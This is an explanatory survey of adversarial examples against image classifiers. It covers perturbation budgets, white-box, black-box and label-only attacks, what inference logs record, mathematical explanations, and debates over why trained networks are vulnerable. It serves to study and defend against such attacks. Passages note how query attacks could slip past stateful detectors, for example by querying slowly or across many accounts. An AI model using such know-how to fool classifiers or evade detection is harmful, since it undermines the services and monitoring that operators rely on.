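# Adversarial examples against deployed machine-learning models: causes, traces in inference logs, transfer and detection

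## What an adversarial example is and what an inference log records

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The input still means the same thing to a person, and often looks identical. The model may assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, though adversarial examples also exist for text, speech, video and malicious software. When a company runs a model as an online service, an attack may leave traces in the inference log, the service's record of requests and the answers it returned.

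The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a pattern too faint for a viewer to see and gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. According to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019), the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

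### Classifiers, scores and confidence

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, x is a row of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, which most experiments rescale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A neural network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training adjusts the weights. The last layer produces one score z for each possible label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

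Scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a picture the scores cat 4.0, dog 3.7 and fox 1.0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 40.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.56, 0.41 and 0.03. The model therefore answers "cat" with 56% confidence. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, and the ratio of two labels' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference between their scores. With two labels, a lead of five points gives a confidence of 99.3%.

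Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, describe the softmax output of a network as a probability distribution over labels, given the input and the training data. The softmax formula does not guarantee that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, especially on inputs unlike its training data. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network misread 89.4% of a set of altered handwritten digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

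The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal and the model's answer changes from one label to another. In the example above, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.3. If small changes to the picture shrink that lead to zero, the picture is on the boundary, and one more step in the same direction makes the model label it "dog". *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the margin between scores to test an attack. A negative margin means the model no longer favours the right label. For defence, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector that treats two nearly equal top probabilities as a sign that an input is close to the boundary. The mathematics of high-dimensional inputs helps explain how many pixel values have to change, and by how much, before the lead disappears.

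### The formal definition

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, give the definition that most of the literature uses. Let x be a naturally occurring input and d a measure of distance between inputs. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. Many experiments let the distance equal ε. They also start from an x that the model classifies correctly, because changing a wrong answer might correct it. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

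This definition relies only on ε, not on human judgment, to keep the meaning the same. The reasoning, which Chen and colleagues spell out, is that a small enough change cannot turn an image of a dog into an image of something else. Whether a given ε is small enough depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25 for handwritten digits, a quarter of the brightness range, arguing that these images are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. Text has no brightness range. A word either changes or does not, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

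*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives a looser definition in its glossary. It requires only that someone has modified the input and that the model misbehaves when in use. This includes changes anyone can see, such as stickers on a road sign, which results under the formal definition do not automatically cover.

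### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Experiments on images mostly use two measures of distance. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

L∞ budgets usually appear as fractions with a denominator of 255, because a common image format stores each brightness value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. All the values may change at once, and each may go up or down independently of the others.

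The two measures can rank the same pair of perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 3,072 values of the 32-by-32 colour picture by eight steps gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing just one value from 0 to 255 gives a perturbation of size 1 by both measures. The first perturbation is about thirty times smaller than the second by L∞ but larger by L2, so a model's resistance under an L∞ budget is weak evidence of its resistance under an L2 budget. Some experiments use a third measure, the number of pixels changed.

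The panda perturbation was tiny even by these standards, with an ε of 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which Goodfellow and colleagues equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change was made to 32-bit numbers and was too small to alter the picture's 8-bit form. If so, saving the altered panda as an ordinary image file would have erased the perturbation, and the attack could not have worked against a service that accepts only such files. A perturbation of eight full steps would survive saving.

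### Early history

The idea of adversarial examples came from work on spam and predates the panda example. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the start of the field to 2004 and object to the habit of dating it to 2014. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes of wording could defeat linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word, and still leave the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began to put the message inside an image, and once filters could extract text from images, spammers covered the images with random noise.

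In 2013, two groups independently developed a general method of searching for errors using the gradient, the direction in input space along which a model's output changes fastest. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, the date of the online copy) tested the method on handwritten digits and on detectors of malicious PDF files. They looked for the input that the model would misclassify most confidently within a maximum distance of the original. They noted that an input just across the decision boundary would also succeed, but that a defender could stop it by moving the decision threshold slightly.

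Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2, that produced a chosen wrong label. They used this method to make AlexNet, then a leading image network, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel value, or between one and two steps on a 255-step scale.

These two searches tend to produce different scores. An input made with the smallest possible change tends to lie right beside the decision boundary, with its top two probabilities almost equal. An input made for maximum confidence lies well past the boundary, and its scores can look like those of a picture that is easy to classify.

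### Ordinary errors and poisoned training data

Models also misclassify pictures that no one has altered. For example, they may label a blurred dog as a cat. Random damage to a picture is far less harmful than a perturbation found by search. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. It got none right on adversarial examples with perturbations roughly a sixteenth as strong. An adversarial example differs from an ordinary mistake because someone started with an input the model handled correctly and searched for a change that would make it fail. A single stored picture seldom contains evidence of that history.

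Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns something false. The error is then part of the model's weights, whereas an adversarial example leaves the weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage and adversarial examples in the deployment stage. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later gives the model an input containing the same pattern. An inference log can contain that later input, but the tampering took place before the log began.

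### What an attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel value affects each score. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, like any customer of an online service. There are many levels of access in between. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the model. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

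Black-box attackers differ in how much of the model's output they can see. If the service returns scores, an attacker who changes a few pixels can see whether the margin shrank, even when the label stays the same. If it returns only the label, most small changes produce no visible difference, and only inputs near the decision boundary reveal anything. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) treats label-only access as the most practical assumption, because widely used applications typically return nothing else. Label-only attacks also take more work. Lee and colleagues report that they can require up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, while Vassilev and colleagues say that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. The count depends on the attack and on how small the perturbation has to be, so neither number is a safe threshold for an alarm.

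A query-based attack builds the adversarial example by sending the target many inputs and learning from its outputs. A transfer attack builds it on a surrogate, another model whose weights the attacker has, and then sends it to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a version in which the attacker sends the target no queries while constructing the input. In other versions, the attacker does query the target. Biggio and colleagues had earlier recommended doing so, where possible, to label the surrogate's training data. Those queries would also appear in the log, though they need not resemble one another.

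Results depend a great deal on the attacker's access to the model. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eleven black-box attacks on models that classify ballot marks and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right under attack. The most effective was Square Attack, which needs the model's scores. ADBA was the most effective of the attacks that use only labels. Transfer attacks built with standard white-box methods generally failed. Anyone reporting robust accuracy therefore needs to state the assumed access as well as the budget.

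### What a log record contains

A record of one request to an image service might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 March 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | When the request arrived |
| Account | 20417 | Which customer sent it |
| Input fingerprint | 7c1e, 90ab, 3f52, d418 | Short codes computed from parts of the picture |
| Label | cat | The answer returned |
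| Top two scores | cat 0.51, dog 0.48 | The two highest softmax probabilities |

To reveal near-duplicate inputs, the log needs a fingerprint that changes little when the input changes little. An ordinary cryptographic checksum changes completely when one pixel value moves by one step, so it can reveal only exact repeats. The detector Blacklight computes separate codes from many small windows of the input, so two nearly identical pictures share many codes. The scores show how close the decision was, which the label alone does not. Here "cat" leads by only three percentage points, which places the picture near a boundary. That alone is no evidence of an attack, since an unclear photograph of a real animal can give the same numbers. Probing shows up, if at all, across many records, which is why the log should include the time and the account.

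A service's log may lack any of these fields, and the image itself is the most likely to be missing. Chen and colleagues argue against storing images because of the cost of storage and the privacy risk of keeping users' queries longer than necessary. A million colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 150 gigabytes uncompressed. The detector they designed stores a compact encoding of each query instead, and only for a limited time, so an attacker who works slowly enough may still be sending queries after the earlier records are deleted. They base their argument on the design of that detector and did not survey what commercial providers keep.

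The account field is missing if a service requires no sign-in, and it is misleading if one attacker holds many accounts. A service that returns only labels still computes the scores and could log them, but if it logs only what it sends out, the near tie in the example is recorded only as "cat". A model that runs entirely on a customer's device may send no requests to its maker, leaving the maker with no log to examine.

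## How mathematics explains a confident error from a small change

Image models often take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. In the simplest explanation of adversarial examples, the model adds up the effects of all these values, so many changes that are each too small to see can produce a large change in its scores. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out this argument for linear models, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs, and then applied it to neural networks.

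### The linear argument

Take a model that chooses between two labels, and let s be the score of the wrong label minus the score of the right one. In a linear model,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the w's are weights, b is a constant and n is the number of input values. A perturbation δ changes s by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker does the most damage by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. Every term then pushes s upwards, and s grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The budget per value stays the same as n increases, but the change in s keeps growing.

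Suppose an image's 150,528 input values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value can change by up to 1/255, one step in an 8-bit image. The worst perturbation raises s, the wrong label's score minus the right label's, by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the right label led by 3 before, the wrong label now leads by about 2.9.

| Change to each value | Lead of the wrong label | Confidence in the wrong label |
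|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 5% |
| One step, random direction | −3.0, give or take 0.015 | 5% |
| One step, worst direction | +2.9 | 95% |
| Two steps, worst direction | +8.8 | over 99.9% |

The table also shows why the model is confident in its error. If all the weights have the same size, changing 76,500 of the values by one step brings the two classes to a tie. Changing the remaining values by one step moves the picture almost as far past the decision boundary as it was in front of it. The wrong class then leads by a few points, which softmax turns into a probability close to 1.

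Random noise rarely does this because its effects mostly cancel. When each value goes up or down at random, the typical change in s is about εm√n, which here is 0.015. The worst-case change is √150,528, or about 388, times larger. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this beyond linear models, showing that if the decision boundaries are flat enough, random noise has to be about √n times larger than the worst-case perturbation to change the answer. However, an attacker does not need the exact worst direction. One who can search only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times larger than the smallest possible one, but that may still be small.

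The cancellation also makes training on random noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits with added random noise of the same maximum size as the attack. The networks misread 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, about the same share as the network trained without noise.

Many neural networks consist of linear pieces, although the whole network is not linear. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers prefer nearly linear networks because they are easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the gradient at the original picture as the list of weights and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a linear model, this finds the worst perturbation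 exactly. A linear classifier that confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time was wrong 99% of the time when attacked with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the method is an approximation, and its success is indirect evidence that the network is close to linear near the picture.

The same experiments included a model that made errors with low confidence. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the score for a label falls as the input moves away from a stored centre. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, against 60.6% on unaltered digits. High confidence therefore seems to come from scores that keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. RBF networks are not an easy replacement, since they generalise poorly to new pictures.

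### Objections to the linear argument

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the original score and the change in it both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays constant. They tested this by enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. At both sizes, a linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbation that fooled it on 99% of the test digits was roughly 0.16 of the brightness range per pixel.

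They then constructed a problem that a linear model solves without having adversarial examples. Every image has random noise in its left half, while its right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also find that image ambiguous.

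The disagreement arises from how the weights relate to the picture. In the worked example, weights of size 0.01 could produce a lead of several hundred points if their signs matched the pattern of light and dark. The lead is only three because the positive and negative terms almost cancel, whereas the terms added by the attacker's perturbation do not. In the black-and-white problem, the useful weights all have the same sign and every pixel they cover differs between the classes, so the original score is already large. High dimension makes a linear model fragile when its weights have little to do with what separates the classes, but the linear argument does not guarantee that this condition holds.

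Another objection to the linear explanation comes from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which tested whether trained neural networks are linear between a picture and its adversarial version. The line between the two crossed many of the network's linear pieces, and lines in the fast gradient sign direction tended to cross more of them than lines in random directions. The paper treats this as a refutation, but the result rules out only exact linearity. A function with many pieces can still be nearly linear if its slope changes little from one piece to the next, and counting the pieces does not measure that change.

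### The geometry of rare errors

A second explanation makes no assumption about how the model computes its answer. It relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional shapes to have almost all their volume or surface close to any boundary that divides them in half.

If a ball of radius 1 has the 1% of its surface nearest the north pole painted red, the red cap begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator in three dimensions, about 0.10 in 500 dimensions, and 0.006 in 150,528 dimensions. The height shrinks because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so in n dimensions a typical coordinate, including the height, is only about 1/√n. In high dimensions, most of the surface therefore lies near the equator, a short distance from the red cap. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how much space must lie close to a set of a given size, shows that no other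 arrangement of the same red area, such as scattered patches, would be farther from the rest of the surface on average.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this to a deliberately simple task in which a model has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33. Doubling this limit would require cutting the error rate to less than two in a million.

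They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used the gradient to search for errors, returning to the sphere after each step so that the altered point still belonged to its original class. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. Across 60 further networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum for each network's error rate.

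The geometry places any errors a model makes close to almost every other point, but it does not make errors inevitable. One network, which squared its internal values instead of using ReLUs, learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data and so had no adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the same design to a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but adversarial examples existed.

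The proof assumes points spread evenly over a sphere, which pictures are not. Gilmer and colleagues checked how far the result carries over to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the digits at an average L2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors could therefore have been about five times farther away than the network's were, so geometry alone does not explain why they were so close.

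A related argument replaces assumptions about natural pictures with the model's error rate under added random noise, which a tester can measure. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses an isoperimetric inequality for normally distributed noise. Suppose someone adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value of a 150,528-value picture, and the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. The typical noisy copy is at an L2 distance of about 39 from the original, but at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of a picture that the model misclassifies.

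### Theorems that cover every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results for the cube of all possible images, where every value runs from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density of a class, with U = 1 for a class that fills the cube evenly and larger values for more concentrated classes. Consider any classifier that assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube. With probability at least

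1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε.

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this probability is 99.97% whatever the number of pixels. A distance of 1 is tiny for images with 150,528 values, since opposite corners of their cube are 388 units apart. But U = 1 describes a class of pure noise. Suppose a class of 32-by-32 colour images evenly filled a smaller cube, half as wide in each of the 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of these images would still look like noise, so real classes are surely more concentrated, yet U would already be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε exceeded about 18, equivalent to changing every value by a third of the brightness range.

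The result is also weak for the L∞ measure that most experiments use. At a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even when U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found a tighter version for classes that take up a small share of the cube, but they also found sets that nearly match the weak bound, so a better proof would not fix this in general. The theorems do not apply to a classifier that answers "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could then push pictures into the "don't know" region.

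Shafahi and colleagues do not attribute vulnerability to dimension alone. They proved that replacing each pixel of a digit image with a b by b block of identical pixels multiplies both the unavoidable L2 perturbation and the length of the image by b. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's results on enlarged digits. In experiments, small colour photographs with 3,072 values were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with 3,136 values, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the measure of distance.

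### Networks with random weights

Other theorems make assumptions about the network and almost none about the data. They concern an untrained network whose weights are drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. The network has one output, and the sign of that output is its answer. Since an untrained network's answers aren't expected to be correct, an adversarial example here means a nearby input that flips the sign.

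The proof in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) has three main steps. First, an input of d ordinary-sized values has a length of about √d, but the random weights cancel so well that the output stays modest. Second, the output's slope in its steepest direction does not shrink as d grows. Third, the slope hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input. Moving the input along that direction by a distance equal to the output divided by the slope is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. Relative to the input's length, this distance is of order 1/√d. For 150,528 values of about 0.5 each, the average change is a third of an 8-bit level, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This is the linear argument again, with the random weights ensuring the cancellation.

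Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this type in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covered fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer, and required each layer to be much narrower than the last. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) showed that one step along the gradient is enough for networks with two layers. Bartlett and colleagues allowed more layers and a wide range of widths. Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. They worked out how the network's outputs at the original and altered inputs vary together, rather than proving that the network is nearly linear. Depth still matters. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that some very deep random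 ReLU networks compute almost the same output for every input, so changing the input does not flip the output's sign.

Many image models are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) extends the results to such networks. The theorem for ReLU networks requires a fixed number of layers. For activation functions that are symmetric about zero, only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and any number of layers of any width can follow. The proof applies an isoperimetric inequality to rotations of the input, and shows that an adversarial example exists but not how to find it. The guaranteed distance, relative to the input, is of order 1/√d, where d is now the number of values at each position. This distance is shorter for typical inputs.

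In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the relative distance to order 1/√N, where N is the number of values in the input, provided most of those values are not close to zero. This is essentially the smallest distance possible. They also proved that a single gradient step finds such an example with at least 95% probability. Their proof needs a fixed number of layers, a limit on how much the width grows between layers, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Like Daniely's ReLU theorem, it also requires the number of values at each position to be large compared with the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values at each of 50,176 positions, and the natural logarithm of 50,176 is about 10.8, so probably neither theorem covers a model that takes ordinary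 photographs as input.

The unspecified constants obscure other requirements. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues takes the logarithm of the widest layer's width, raises it to at least the 240th power, and assumes that even the narrowest layer is wider than the result. No network that anyone could build is close to that wide. The proof therefore does not establish that adversarial examples appear at ordinary widths, though they may well do so.

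The larger gap is between random and trained weights. Training fits the weights to patterns in the data, which might reduce the cancellation, as in the black-and-white problem, or create sensitivities that random weights lack. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even digits. They scaled each digit to a length of 28, so that the theorem's 1/√d corresponds to a distance of 1, and found an adversarial example within a few units of most of the 1,000 digits they tested. This result fits the theorem, but the task was simple and the networks had only 100 neurons per hidden layer. Daniely also cites proofs that adversarial examples exist in some trained two-layer networks.

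### Human vision as a test

People also classify what they see from millions of inputs, the signals of the light-sensitive cells in each eye. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, "or at least the perturbations ...". The qualification matters because an attacker can calculate the gradient of a network but not of a brain, so people may have adversarial examples of their own that no one knows how to find.

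Even so, nerve cells also combine many inputs, so if adding up many small effects were enough to cause the problem, people should be about as easy to fool as networks. The linear argument therefore also depends on its extra premise, that a network's weights are poorly matched to what separates the classes.

The comparison with people is a bigger problem for theorems that cover every classifier, because a person sorting pictures is also a classifier. Daniely and Schacham argue that adversarial examples are puzzling because people solve the same task without suffering from them, so the interesting cases are those in which some robust classifier exists. A lower error rate on ordinary pictures is unlikely to be the whole reason people are harder to fool. The geometric argument implies that if people make fewer errors, those errors are farther away, but Tanay and Griffin noted in 2016 that deep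 networks already outperformed people on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs.

Theorems about networks with random weights are compatible with robust human vision, since no one supposes that the brain's connections are random. The theorems may not apply to trained networks either, so they cannot settle whether a deployed model is vulnerable to small changes.

### What proofs can and cannot show

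Proofs and worked counterexamples are most useful for ruling explanations out. The black-and-white problem rules out the idea that linearity alone causes adversarial examples, and the perfect network on the spheres rules out the idea that high dimension alone does. Adversarial examples on the spheres lie among the natural data, although several proposed defences assume that they lie away from it. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that no detector for that task could find a mark of tampering in a single input, but they do not claim that this holds for photographs.

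Proving that an adversarial example exists does not prove that an attacker can find it. Finding the nearest error is, in general, computationally intractable, and Shafahi and colleagues suggest that such difficulty could protect a model in practice. The theorems about gradient steps give a method for finding an adversarial example, but it requires the model's weights. None of the results above gives the number of queries a black-box attacker would need.

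A proof also cannot show that a particular model meets the proof's assumptions. Shafahi and colleagues concede that the exact distribution of real images is unknowable, so no one can calculate U for photographs of dogs. Researchers can inspect a trained network's weights, though. Explanations that depend on what training puts into those weights, such as non-robust features, superposition or the dimension of class regions, need experiments on trained networks.

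## Experiments that test why trained networks have adversarial examples

Three explanations of adversarial examples concern what a network learns in training. The first is that networks rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. The second is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The third and newest is that class regions, the sets of inputs that a network confidently assigns to each class, extend through nearly the whole space of possible images, so every image is close to inputs that the network assigns to a wrong class.

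Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the fact that ordinary training rewards only accuracy. A network will therefore use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each feature averages zero over all the data. A feature is useful if

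average of y · f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every input:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. For example, photographs of dogs might contain a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels two brightness steps too bright and two steps too dark, and photographs of cats the reverse. Nobody would notice the pattern, but a network could separate the classes very well by adding it up over thousands of values. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could replace the dog checkerboard with a cat checkerboard three times as strong.

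To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels all look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that "cat" became "deer".
3. They altered the picture until the network assigned it to the target class, within an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the picture, that is a little over two brightness steps per value.
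4. They stored the altered picture with the target class as its label.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, using ordinary training.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of the test photographs right after training on random targets and 43.7% after training on targets set by the fixed rule. A network trained on the original pictures got 95.3% right. On nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, the corresponding figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

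The result for the fixed rule is lower but more informative. Every training picture labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would label new cats "deer" and get almost nothing right. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to identify deer in unaltered photographs.

### Objections to the mislabelled pictures

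With random targets, part of the accuracy could come from visible patterns. The original content no longer predicts the label, so the new network could learn from even a slightly strengthened outline of a deer. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 23.5% after training on the random targets, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed rule. Goh concluded that the fixed-rule result is better supported.

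Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1% of test pictures right, used it to label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabeled. A new network trained on those pictures with their wrong labels got 49.7% of the test pictures right. Wallace regards both experiments as distillation, in which one network's labels pass on what it has learned to another.

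Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* but argue that it supports their case. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A network trained on this mistake learns to link green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. In their view, distillation could produce an accurate network only if it passed on useful features. Wallace's result still weakens the inference from the accuracy figures, because it shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without perturbations.

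*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents a counterexample to a purely feature-based account. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others of the same design, each from a different random start. His attack alters a picture so that the target gives a chosen wrong label while the other ten still favour the right one. This discourages the attack from using patterns that the networks share and pushes it towards quirks of the target. Under a budget of 8/255, the attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

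Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of adversarial example. He scored each new network twice on unaltered test pictures, once against the correct labels and once against labels shifted by the rule, which made "deer" the right answer for a cat.

| Attack that produced the training pictures | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
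| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his examples learned the visible content and almost nothing else. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of one network that are unrelated to patterns in the data. His results also answer part of Wallace's objection, because the original network labeled these examples too, yet a new network could not learn to classify from them.

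The standard attacks in the table also raise a smaller problem for the claim by Engstrom and colleagues that networks trained on their fixed-rule set follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones. Under Nakkiran's L∞ budget, the networks followed the visible patterns more (40.4%, against 23.7% for the hidden ones), so the preference depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

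Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples using training data with no faint patterns to exploit. Each picture was all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per value, and one label in ten was wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, on 10,000 of the pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test picture, although the same network had been robust after one pass through the data. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to change its output sharply between nearly identical pictures, and an attacker can exploit these sharp changes.

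Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not remove the vulnerability, because some of it comes from patterns that help with ordinary pictures. They said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, so Nakkiran's results are compatible with their claim. Nakkiran also objected that under their formal definition every dataset has non-robust features, because for any robust feature someone can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition does not fully capture what they mean, so their case rests on the experiments.

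### Adversarial training

If networks use faint patterns because ordinary training gives them no reason not to, a different kind of training should make them stop. Adversarial training looks for weights that minimise

average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y),

where the loss measures how badly the network does on an input x with the correct label y. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the perturbation.

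Each weight update begins with an attack on the current network. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps along the gradient and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The update then adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely for the altered picture. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps, so each update took about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

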